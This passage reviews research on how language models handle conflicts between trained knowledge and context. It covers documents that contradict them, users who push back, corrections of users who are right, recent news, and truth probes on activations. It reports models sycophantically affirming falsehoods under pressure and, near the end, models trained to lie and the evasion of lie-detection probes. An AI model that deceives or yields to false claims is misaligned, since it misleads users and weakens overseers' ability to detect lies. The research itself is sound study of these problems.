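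Wu and colleagues measured that confidence for the models whose token probabilities were available. The higher the probability of a model's original answer, the less often the model followed the passage. When the probability was ten percentage points higher, models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. This result concerns confidence, which exposure may raise but which also depends on other factors, such as how many plausible answers a question has.

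They also tried using confidence to settle the conflict. They ranked the model's answers by confidence, separately for answers given without a passage and answers given with one, and kept the original answer if it ranked higher in its group than the new answer did in the other. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct passage rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

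### Documents and newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. He grouped the questions by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and contradicted each answer with a sentence that gave a different answer of the same type. When that sentence simply preceded the question, most models followed it almost every time. GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time, with no real difference between obscure and well-known subjects.

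Popularity mattered more in the version where the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user said that a new source disagreed. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model then switched to the false answer. Replies that gave neither answer count as not switching.

| Model | Least viewed subjects | Middle group | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 88% | 72% |
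| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 79% | 54% |

Four of the five models switched clearly less often on popular subjects, though only DeepSeek V3 ever switched less than half the time. Its rates were low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. It kept its original answer only about a fifth of the time. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and they presumably knew less about the obscure subjects, so many of the answers they abandoned may have been guesses. As with attested conclusions, a fairer test would compare popular and obscure facts that the model accepts with equal confidence.

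Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they followed it essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, and DeepSeek 71%. So a model may repeat a document's claim only because it interprets that as the task, and it may still give its original answer when asked for it.

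Popularity also does not have this effect in every model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Seventeen models gave the capital they remembered, rather than the one in the prompt, noticeably more often for countries with frequently used names. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the frequency of the name made no difference.

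They offer two explanations. One is that models trained on enough text learn even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly. Qwen3's developers report using 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia was trained on. This explanation would also fit Jeripity Venkata's results, because his least viewed subjects include films with a few dozen page views a month, and no country is that obscure. The other explanation is that word frequencies in general text are a poor proxy for those in Qwen3's training data, which isn't public.

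The wording of the question could affect the answer far more than the choice of country. Qwen3-14B's rate of giving the capital it had learned in training changed by up to 95 percentage points when the question began with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format. A test that uses only one template could therefore suggest either that the model keeps to what it learned or that it goes along with the contradiction.

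A model can also fail to follow a document for reasons other than a conflicting belief. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, with fictitious ones. The questions still required the same reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed along with the passage, all nine models tested did significantly worse with the fictitious version. Yet when they got these questions wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real passage. Familiar material seems to help models work through a text, and without it they make errors that have little to do with remembered facts.

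### Users who insist

Users often contradict a model without giving evidence. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes an experiment that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, from "A square has five sides" to obscure factual errors, and presented each one to a model 50 times in the same conversation. They tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

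GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statements on 12.3% of turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. When the researchers argued with increasing force instead of just repeating themselves, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns. That figure is uncertain because the model was often sarcastic, and the people classifying its replies disagreed more about them than about any other model's.

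Kelley's *Study*, the university's account, reports that all seven models were more susceptible to false statements on obscure topics, and takes this to imply that models resist more firmly when they have had more training data on a topic. That is plausible, but a model is also less likely to know that an obscure claim is false, so it may have no contrary belief to give up. The experiment also used only false statements, so a model that rejected everything a user said would have scored perfectly. All seven models have since been superseded.

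Being certain of an answer only partly protects a model from abandoning it under pushback. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often models switch answers when challenged, first on all questions and then only on those where the model showed no uncertainty beforehand. Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 52.3% of all medical diagnosis questions and 48.9% of those where it had seemed certain. For Mistral 3.2 24B on economics, the rates were 19.8% and 13.5%. The rates for all questions include the certain answers, so the difference between certain and uncertain answers must be somewhat larger.

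The user's wording also affects whether a model changes its answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed between 15% and 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of disagreeing from the effect of offering an alternative answer. For short factual questions, the alternative answer accounted for almost all of the effect. A user who says "I think it's London" may therefore change the model's answer mainly by putting "London" into the prompt, much as the documents about Poland did. If so, some apparent deference to the user is competition between a name familiar from training and one that has just appeared in the prompt.

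Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested models on claims the models had made up themselves. As one of the researchers explains in Stuff (2026), a model first writes true and false statements about a film or book, then judges them in a separate conversation, and then faces a user who presses one of the false ones. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek (Evans, 2026, *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem*). RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that the follow-up nudge raised agreement with false claims by 28 percent. Models that invented a reference to Hitler in a film often surrounded it with accurate historical details. Their knowledge of Hitler evidently did not stop them from accepting a scene that never existed, and it may have helped them make the scene convincing.

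### When the user is right

A model can also be too firm and reject a correct statement. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 post by the blogger shubhamg, reports a study of about 2,250 model calls that began with a question about the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In one episode, Jerry denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*, and the police officer he is dating has him take a lie detector test. George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. The blogger asked about the episode in a casual message full of typos, which correctly assumed that Jerry was hiding his taste in television. Claude Opus 4.8 replied that it was George, gave George a police officer girlfriend with an invented name, and reassigned George's best-known line to Jerry.

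The blogger repeated the question many times with web search turned off. The first column below shows how often each model gave a wrong answer when asked directly who took the test. The other two show how often it corrected a user who was right.

| Model | Direct question | Casual message | Typos removed, with the Claude app's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
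| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (declined every time) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Opus 4.8 almost always answered correctly when asked directly, yet it rejected the same answer when a user gave it. Sonnet 4.6 never answered the direct question correctly, but it accepted the correct answer when the user mentioned it casually. An experimenter who saw only the middle column would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 knew the episode better than Opus 4.8.

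shubhamg's explanation is that models defend whichever version of a story comes most easily, usually the one that people retell most or the one that best suits the characters. Another example supports this. In *Arrested Development*, George Michael sets fire to the family's banana stand with his father Michael's approval, but the famous line about burning it down belongs to Michael. When told what actually happens, models insisted in 11 of 16 replies that Michael acted alone.

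However, nobody counted how often either version occurs in the training data, and a model could cast George as the liar because lying fits his character, even if it had never read that he took the test. Retellings alone also don't easily explain Sonnet 5's answers. When it wrongly corrected the user, it named Elaine or Kramer, never George, though it had presumably learned from much of the same web text as Opus 4.8.

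The wrong corrections in the study all concerned fiction. With real people, the typical error was unwarranted doubt. When asked about the sinking of the ship *Empress of Ireland*, a model stated the official finding plainly, but when a user asserted the same finding, the model disputed it or asked for sources in all five tries. According to shubhamg's summary, models raised such doubts only about real people, but the detailed results include some about fiction. In two or three of five tries, for instance, Fable 5 denied that a real episode of *Frasier* existed.

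The study has serious limits, most of which its author points out. The large effect of casual wording comes from one question. In a smaller comparison, messy wording raised Opus 4.8's wrong corrections on that question from 1 in 8 to 5 in 8, but caused no wrong corrections on five better-known facts. Most conditions had between 5 and 36 tries, so a result such as 2 in 30 could easily reflect a true rate of 15%. All the systematic data come from Claude models. The author registered the plan before collecting data but dropped two of its comparisons, and labels everything after the initial pilot exploratory.

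The original grading rule also caused problems. It took the first character named in a reply as the model's answer, which produced about ten false findings before the author noticed. It also missed real errors, marking 12 of Sonnet 5's 13 wrong corrections as right, because it checked only for Jerry and George. The published figures come from rereading the replies, but Claude models did most of the rereading, and the author spot-checked it.

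### News from after training

Claims about recent events are harder for a model to judge, because a true report can be as unfamiliar as an invented one. Suppose a model remembers 95% of major events from the period its training data covers. If a user mentions a major event from that period and the model doesn't recognize it, the event probably didn't happen, since the model would fail to recognize only 5% of real events but every invented one. For events after the training data ends, the model would recognize neither real nor invented ones, so its unfamiliarity with an event is not evidence either way. A model that answers "that didn't happen" in this case is treating unfamiliarity as falsehood.

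Familiar facts can also go out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has seen many statements that Argentina hold the title, but none that Spain took it from them. Those statements may all have been true when they were written, so the model would have good grounds for holding firmly to a claim that is now out of date.

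Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about such events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on news from successive periods to find where their knowledge ends. For events after that point, Gemma 3-4B declined to answer 13% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99%. Declining is the better response when a model cannot look anything up. It is different from denying that the event took place, so these rates don't measure how often a model would contradict a user who reported the news correctly.

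A model can also wrongly deny knowing about an event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of events from November 2023 onward. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave information about the November 15 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which governments had announced only a week before it took place. The model's earlier denials had matched its stated cutoff date rather than what it had learned.

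Giving the model a relevant article largely solves the problem of missing knowledge. On *ClashEval*'s news questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9% to 97% when it received the correct passage. A search tool can supply such articles, but only if the model uses it. In the *Seinfeld* study, shubhamg gave the models an optional search tool and recorded whether they searched before answering. Opus 4.8 answered from memory in 45 of 48 tries, and 18 of those answers were wrong. Opus 5 always searched when it had a large reasoning budget, but adding the Claude app's instructions reduced its search rate to 17%. Search rates could be much higher for current events, because a question about a 1995 sitcom episode gives little indication that the model's knowledge is out of date.

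Search also gives a model access to what people have published so far. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the chatbots it asked described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. With search, a model's answer about breaking news depends less on what was familiar in training and more on how quickly a reliable source covers the event.

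### Firmness that tracks evidence

A model that changes its answers according to the evidence should resist a bare assertion, give more weight to a reliable source, and accept a correction that is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this by having either the user or a source described as reliable endorse the same answer, including correct answers to questions that the model had initially got wrong. Opus 5 was firmer than Sonnet 5 but responded less to the quality of the evidence. It adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the reliable source, a rise of 6 points, while Sonnet 5's rate rose 20 points, from 78% to 98%. Opus 5 was also reluctant to adopt the reliable source's suggestion when it was correct.

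Room to reason can help a model respond to a challenge without simply giving in. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counted both the correct answers that models abandoned under pushback and the wrong ones they fixed. The balance depended on how much the model could write before its final answer. With enough room, a challenge with no new information could lead the model to find its own mistake.

Neither comparison varies how familiar the disputed fact is, so neither shows whether exposure makes a model ignore good evidence. Jeripity Venkata's results can't show this either, because his documents were all deliberately wrong. Being harder to persuade about famous films was therefore an advantage, and it was reasonable because the popular answer about who directed a film is nearly always correct. Sticking to a familiar answer differs from sticking to a correct one only where the familiar answer is wrong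 or out of date, as with the banana stand and the World Cup. Experimenters can create more such cases by implanting a false belief through extra training and then contradicting it.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues, who compared stable facts with ones that change over time or that people dispute. Models were harder to persuade about the changeable facts, and a fact's changeability predicted resistance to new context better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who wrote a book. Some resistance may be sensible for disputed facts, since a single document rarely settles a controversy. But models should be easier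 to persuade about facts that change with time, such as who holds a title or an office, because those are the facts on which a newer document is most likely to be right.

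## What internal activations show about truth and familiarity

A model that gives in to a user may still have activations that mark the user's claim as false. A probe could reveal this, but only if it detects truth rather than familiarity. In simple statements about cities, truth and familiarity largely coincide, because most true statements pair names that often occur together and most false ones don't.

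### Truth, probability and common belief

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used negation to separate truth from probability. "The city of Surat is not located in India" is false even though its ending is probable, so a probe that tracked only probability would tend to mislabel negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a probe to text that was neither true nor false, some with a likely final word and some with an unlikely one. That probe did better than guessing on plain statements about cities but poorly overall, especially where truth and probability diverged. Probes fitted to true and false statements transferred better to new subjects, particularly in larger models.

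These results are evidence that activations carry more information about truth than the probability of the words does, but they don't rule out every other property that coincides with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann raised this broader objection in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. A probe learns from the labels in its sample, so it may pick up any property that matches them, such as being widely believed. Negated statements don't separate that property from truth, since almost anyone who knows where Surat is would agree that it is not in Peru. Popular misconceptions and little-known truths would separate the two, but both are uncommon in lists of cities.

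Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes of LLaMA-30B can fail in practice. One type, which Azaria and Mitchell had introduced, did not work even on negated versions of the statements it was trained on.

### Rewording true and false statements

A probe can fail on negated statements because it learned the wrong rule, even if the model represents them well. To test the representations themselves, Haller and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*) trained a new probe on each altered version of their statements and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If this probe also does badly, the activations it reads no longer separate true from false in a form it can use.

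Researchers studied ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The test material included simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the science test OpenBookQA, each joined to a right or wrong answer. They altered the text with typos, stray punctuation, negation, "Yoda speak" and translation into French and Spanish. They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a prompt with six examples that asks the model whether a statement is correct.

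The measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of true statements accepted against the share of false ones accepted at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, it measures discrimination, not readiness to accept statements as true. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5.

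For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements in their original wording. AUC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the statements less probable under the model. It fell faster for the third method, which relies on the model's answer, than for either probe.

Haller and colleagues summarize each decline with the slope of a line relating AUC to average perplexity. They call the slopes standardized, but some are steeper than −1, which is impossible for a fully standardized slope with a single predictor. The values are therefore best used for rough comparisons. The table gives some of the slopes for the neural-network probe, with standard errors.

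| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | +0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |

The decline is clear in the Llama models, but Gemma 3 4B shows no reliable decline on any of the four datasets. Its linear probe has a slope and standard error of 0.00 on all four, which could happen if the probe never learned anything. The lack of decline therefore may not mean that the model's representations are robust.

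The steep slope for the largest Llama model is also hard to interpret. With the method based on the model's answers, the 70B model declined less on simple statements than the 8B model did. A larger model's activations contain more numbers for a probe to fit, but the researchers had no more statements to train it on. The probe may therefore be less accurate on noisy text even if the model handles that text better.

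To test whether the decline is limited to facts the models never knew well, Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The probe's AUC was higher for these questions, but it fell at least as steeply when the wording changed, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for all questions. However, the model had answered the questions in their original wording. It might have got the altered ones wrong, in which case the probe's decline would match a decline in the model's answers.

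### Whether unfamiliar wording is to blame

Haller and colleagues conclude that the representation of truth depends on a statement's resemblance to the training data. Their results support this only partly, because most of the alterations also damage the text. Punctuation after every fifth character breaks words into unusual tokens, so the model has to identify the words before it can use information about them. A useful control would fit probes for something other than truth, such as whether a statement is about an animal or a city. If those probes declined as much, the model would be losing the meaning of the text in general.

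Translation is a better test in this respect because it leaves the text intact. It lowered AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Errors by the translation program could have contributed to that drop, and so could the choice of layer. The researchers picked the layer that worked best for the original statements and used it for every altered version, but if the model processes French more slowly, the relevant information might appear a few layers later.

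Negation had no effect on the two probes' AUC, but this doesn't show that they detect truth rather than familiar pairings. Every statement in the negated version contains a negation, so the familiar pairings are now the false ones, and a new probe fitted to that version could still rely on them by reversing its weights. A single probe fitted to plain and negated statements together couldn't do this. The third method did get worse with negation, which is consistent with the models sometimes answering as if "not" were absent.

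Haller and colleagues also asked whether models represent truth more robustly on subjects that are better covered in training. Using perplexity as a stand-in for coverage, they found no sign of this across the MMLU topics. If anything, the representations were less robust on better-covered topics.

| Topic | Perplexity | Average length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 19 | −0.20 |
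| Sociology | 16.0 | 22 | −0.57 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 27 | −0.79 |
| High school world history | 8.5 | 238 | −2.04 |
| High school US history | 6.3 | 215 | −1.80 |
| Professional medicine | 5.0 | 111 | −2.25 |

Question length is a simpler explanation for this pattern than the paper's suggestion that more training text may do little for robustness. The five topics with the longest questions are also the five with the steepest slopes. Long questions also tend to have low perplexity, because the earlier part of a passage helps a model predict the rest. A history question that quotes a long source can therefore seem familiar even if few documents discuss its subject.

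How the slope is calculated may add to the problem. If typos raised perplexity by half in both electrical engineering and professional medicine, it would rise by almost 10 in the first and by 2.5 in the second. If AUC fell equally in both, the slope for medicine would be nearly four times as steep, unless the calculation rescales perplexity separately for each topic.

Some topics that appear robust also started with a low AUC, which left little room for it to fall. Virology has a slope of only −0.05, but its AUC was 0.59 before any alteration. A fairer comparison would match topics on question length and initial AUC, and count how many training documents discuss each one. The topic results show that low perplexity doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't settle what role exposure plays.

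### Relabeling statements in P-StaT

Dies and colleagues changed the labels used to fit a probe, not the wording of the statements. Their data contain almost equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so a probe that relied only on familiar pairings would misclassify many of them.

The researchers' probe, sAwMIL, uses the activations of all of a statement's tokens and fits separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". At baseline, they label only real truths as "true" and all false, fictional and invented statements as "not true". They then move one group, such as the invented statements, into the "true" class and refit the probe. A retraction is a held-out true statement that the first probe classifies as true but the second does not.

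In this procedure, a retraction means that a boundary fitted under new labels puts the statement on the other side. The model itself doesn't change, and nobody asks it anything. Dies and colleagues also use "retraction" for the prompt experiments, which are quite different because the model's own answer changed.

The control is random noise with the same average and spread as real activations. It has no meaning, so it can't be familiar or unfamiliar as a statement. The table shows retractions as a percentage of all held-out true statements. The two figures for the current version are for the original and second invented sets. The two for fiction are for the full set and the statements that are correct in their story.

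| | City locations | Medical indications | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, invented | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| January 2026, fictional | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 4.1, 1.2 |
| January 2026, noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Current, invented | 0.7, 0.9 | 2.7, 2.8 | 4.1, 4.7 |
| Current, fictional | 2.1, 1.7 | 1.7, 1.8 | 4.2, 4.0 |
| Current, noise | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The 32.7% for word definitions, already in the late 2025 version, was by far the largest effect of invented statements on the probe. It was 47% when measured as a share of the truths that the probe accepted at baseline. In the current version, the original invented set causes slightly fewer retractions for words than the full fictional set, and both are close to noise. For cities, the order has reversed, and the full fictional set now causes at least twice as many retractions as the full invented set. The numbers are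 small, though. A typical test of 625 true city statements has about 5 retractions with either invented set and 13 with the fictional one.

Medicine is the only domain where invented statements are still visibly more disruptive than fictional ones, and there they are no more disruptive than noise. The probe results in the current version therefore give little support to the idea that unfamiliar statements are especially disruptive, and the evidence for it now comes mainly from the prompt experiments.

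In January, the researchers also wrote that familiarity "governs" stability in both activations and behaviour, but the current title uses "associated with" instead. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, and in the probe results even an association is hard to see outside medicine.

### Why the versions differ

The current version covers the 16 earlier models and five new ones. In January, the 16 produced 3,233 retractions of word definitions with the invented statements, but all 21 now produce 522 with the same set. Adding models can't lower the total, so the results for the earlier 16 must be very different now.

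The change in labels may be the reason. In January, there was only one set of invented statements, so moving it into the "true" class moved every invented statement. Treating strange words as a sign of truth would therefore have improved the probe's fit. The current version has two sets, and one always remains in the "not true" class. The probe now has to classify "Dostab is a scencer" as true and "Tsngawnol is a hapxay" as not true. Fitting discourages the earlier rule because it would get the second statement wrong.

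The January labels show what happens to a probe when all unfamiliar statements count as true, and the current labels show what happens when one style counts as true and another does not. Only the January version is directly comparable to the fictional condition, in which the labels of all fictional statements change together. The later result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does show how much the effect depends on the choice of labels.

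The new labels could also explain why fictional cities cause more retractions than before. They move fiction out of the "not true" class but leave in the second invented set, whose names are spelled like fictional ones. The probe must then separate Quahog from made-up names that look like it, which it did not have to do under the January labels.

Other details may also have changed. The baseline probe accepted about 70% of true word definitions in January and accepts 82% now, even though the second invented set gives it more statements to reject. Fitting the current probe with both invented sets in the "true" class would test how much the labels matter. If word retractions returned to about a third, the labels would be the main cause.

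### What the expansions add

In the current version, moving the original invented word definitions into the "true" class causes 522 retractions but 1,368 expansions, in which the new probe accepts a truth that the old one rejected. The new probe therefore accepts more true statements overall. A general shift toward classifying statements as true would have this effect, and such a shift is a natural consequence of fitting a probe with many more statements labeled true. The published counts don't cover false statements, so they can't show whether the probe also accepts more falsehoods.

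Expansions also make familiarity a less likely explanation. Among word definitions that the baseline probe rejected, the new probe accepts 60% after the original invented set moves, 45% after the full fictional set does, and 32% after the second invented set does. For medicine, the figures are 52%, 37% and 23%. If familiarity determined the size of the change, the two invented sets should both produce larger changes than the fictional set or both produce smaller ones, but the fictional set falls between them. Set size can't explain the difference between the two invented sets in medicine, because each contains 1,000 statements. A more likely cause is that the original set imitates the names in true and false statements, which may make its activations more similar to theirs.

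### Closeness in activation space

This suggests that the January result may instead be due to how close invented statements are to true ones. Each statement's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so that statements with similar activations lie close together. A probe can move a group of statements into the "true" class with little effect on the true statements if the group lies far from them, but if it lies among them, the probe's boundary has to change where the true statements are.

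In January, Dies and colleagues published a comparison that fits this account. They measured the Wasserstein distance between groups of statements, which is roughly how far the points in one group would have to shift, on average, to match another group. True and false statements lay close together in all three subjects. Invented statements were relatively close to both, while fictional ones were farther away. The distance between fictional and factual statements was smallest for word definitions, the subject in which moving the full fictional set also caused the most retractions.

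Closeness may be especially disruptive when a large group moves. With the current set sizes, the word data contain 2,469 true statements, 2,531 false ones, 2,448 fictional ones and 3,500 from the original invented set. Leaving noise aside, a probe that accepted only the invented statements would classify 77% of the statements correctly under the January labels, while rejecting every true statement. The same rule would correctly classify 65% of the city statements and 62% of the medical ones. Unless the fitting procedure compensates for group size, rejecting true statements therefore improves a probe's accuracy more for word definitions than for the other subjects, however familiar the words are.

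A second probe in the current version also suggests that group size may matter. It uses the difference between the average activations of the "true" and "not true" classes, a method from Marks and Tegmark. For cities, the results correspond to the number of statements that change labels.

| Group moved into the "true" class | Statements in the full set | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Original invented | 1,752 | 7.1% |
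| Second invented | 960 | 6.5% |
| All fictional | 700 | 4.8% |
| Fictional, correct in their story | 350 | 1.2% |

With this probe, invented statements cause more retractions than fictional ones in all three subjects, which on its own would support the January conclusion. But noise causes far more retractions than either, 32% for cities and 49% for medicine, even though it has no content that could be familiar or unfamiliar. Dies and colleagues attribute the instability to the probe's dependence on group averages and consider the probe less suitable than sAwMIL.

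Closeness and familiarity partly overlap as explanations. Fictional statements may form a distant group because the model recognizes them as fiction, in which case familiarity would affect the probe by changing where their activations lie. But spelling and style could produce the same distance.

The second invented set combines unfamiliar names with fictional spelling, so it could have helped to separate these possibilities. If its statements lay near the fictional ones, spelling would be a good explanation for the distance. The current version doesn't settle this, because it reports distances only between statements of the same kind, not between each kind and the true statements. Researchers could test the role of closeness directly by selecting equal numbers of fictional and invented statements equally far from the true ones, moving each group into the "true" class, and comparing the retractions.

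### Whether answers depend on the probed direction

Even a probe that accurately separates true statements from false ones may rely on information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this by asking models to play a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families labeled as true between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' readings for these falsehoods also moved closer to "true".

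Ghosh then removed the truth direction from the activations, so the models could no longer use whatever information it carried. This reduced the effect of the role by at most 13%, and in some cases not at all. If the direction had produced the answers, the effect should have largely disappeared. For example, if the role had raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, reducing that effect by 13% would still leave acceptance at about 57%.

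A second probe, placed where the model gives its answer, addresses the possible objection that the first probe read the activations before the answer had formed. The second probe's output correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well without reading the part of the activations that produces it. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when a light form of extra training replaced the instruction to play a role.

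These experiments used only linear probes, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. A model may also encode the same information in several directions, so that it remains available after one is removed. The result shows that the probed direction is mostly unnecessary for this kind of answer, but it doesn't rule out an internal representation of truth that affects the models' output.

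The shift in the readings also rules out the simple account in which the probe measures only how often a statement occurred in training. Playing a role doesn't change that frequency, so the readings should have been the same with and without the role. The probe could still be measuring how well a statement fits the kind of text the model is producing. "The Sun goes around the Earth", for example, would fit a text by a scholar of 1500. This account matches the idea from Ravfogel and colleagues' work that models separate documents by whether their statements tend to agree with most of the training text.

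A related study, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, pairs falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topic that the figure would not have believed. All are false today, so a difference in the probe's readings can't come from truth, but it could still come from familiarity. Famous errors, such as the belief that the Sun orbits the Earth, appear in many modern books, while a falsehood that nobody believed may appear in none. Comparing each statement's readings with and without the role would remove the effect of familiarity, because how often the statement appeared in training doesn't change.

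### Probes on new questions and new models

A probe that has learned an accidental feature of one dataset should perform worse on another. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such features from the training data. They had three small models answer quiz questions from TriviaQA, each in up to 32 different ways, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word correctly described the answer.

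Bhandari and colleagues followed each answer, correct or wrong, with one of two words, using both words equally often. Because the word was appropriate half the time for any given answer, the answer's length, style or familiarity alone couldn't predict whether the word was appropriate. They compared a probe trained on this balanced design with an ordinary probe that predicts directly whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 2 2B, both had an AUC of about 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the ordinary probe's AUC fell to 0.54 and the balanced probe's to 0.65.

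The balanced probes also did better than the ordinary ones in five of the six tests on other datasets. This suggests that ordinary probes learn features that work only within their own dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different positions, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement.

Balancing doesn't remove familiarity completely either, because a probe can still combine it with the added word. Suppose 70% of familiar-looking answers are correct and 70% of unfamiliar-looking ones are wrong. A probe could predict that "True" is appropriate after a familiar-looking answer and "False" after an unfamiliar-looking one, and it would be right 70% of the time without using any information about truth. A small neural network can easily learn to do this. Bhandari and colleagues found that neural-network probes usually outperformed linear ones, which they take as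 evidence that one direction doesn't capture the whole signal. Some of the advantage could come from combining familiarity with the added word.

Their test sets offer better protection, at least for familiar subjects. The researchers kept at most one correct and one wrong answer to each question. When both are present, they share the same question and subject, so the probe can't use the subject's fame to distinguish them. One answer may still be more familiar than the other. Researchers could control for that too by choosing pairs of answers that are about equally common in the training data.

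The most interesting result for familiarity came when Bhandari and colleagues gave the probe less information. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers. The researchers compressed these into fewer combinations that preserved as much of the overall variation as possible, then refitted the probe. The table shows how much of the probe's advantage over guessing remained.

| Combinations kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
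|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | Not detectable |

The probe did almost as well on HaluEval, another set of questions, as on TriviaQA, even after heavy compression. On PopQA, however, the signal was gone with 16 combinations. The compact part of the signal may reflect how easily the model recalls well-known facts, while information about obscure ones is spread more thinly. But PopQA's questions are also often ambiguous, and the models more often asked for clarification, which the automatic scoring counted as a wrong answer. The test also used only one small model. Splitting PopQA by the popularity of its subjects would show whether the loss is concentrated among the obscure ones.

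Probes can also fail to transfer to models that have had special training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, first tested lie detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, whose prompts told them to lie or gave them another reason to. Two activation probes, a method based on output probabilities and a judge that read the models' written reasoning all worked better on more capable models.

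The researchers then used 13 models that they had trained to say the opposite of what they believed. They checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on separate tasks. The two activation probes and the method based on output probabilities became much less accurate. The judge that read the reasoning still averaged 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

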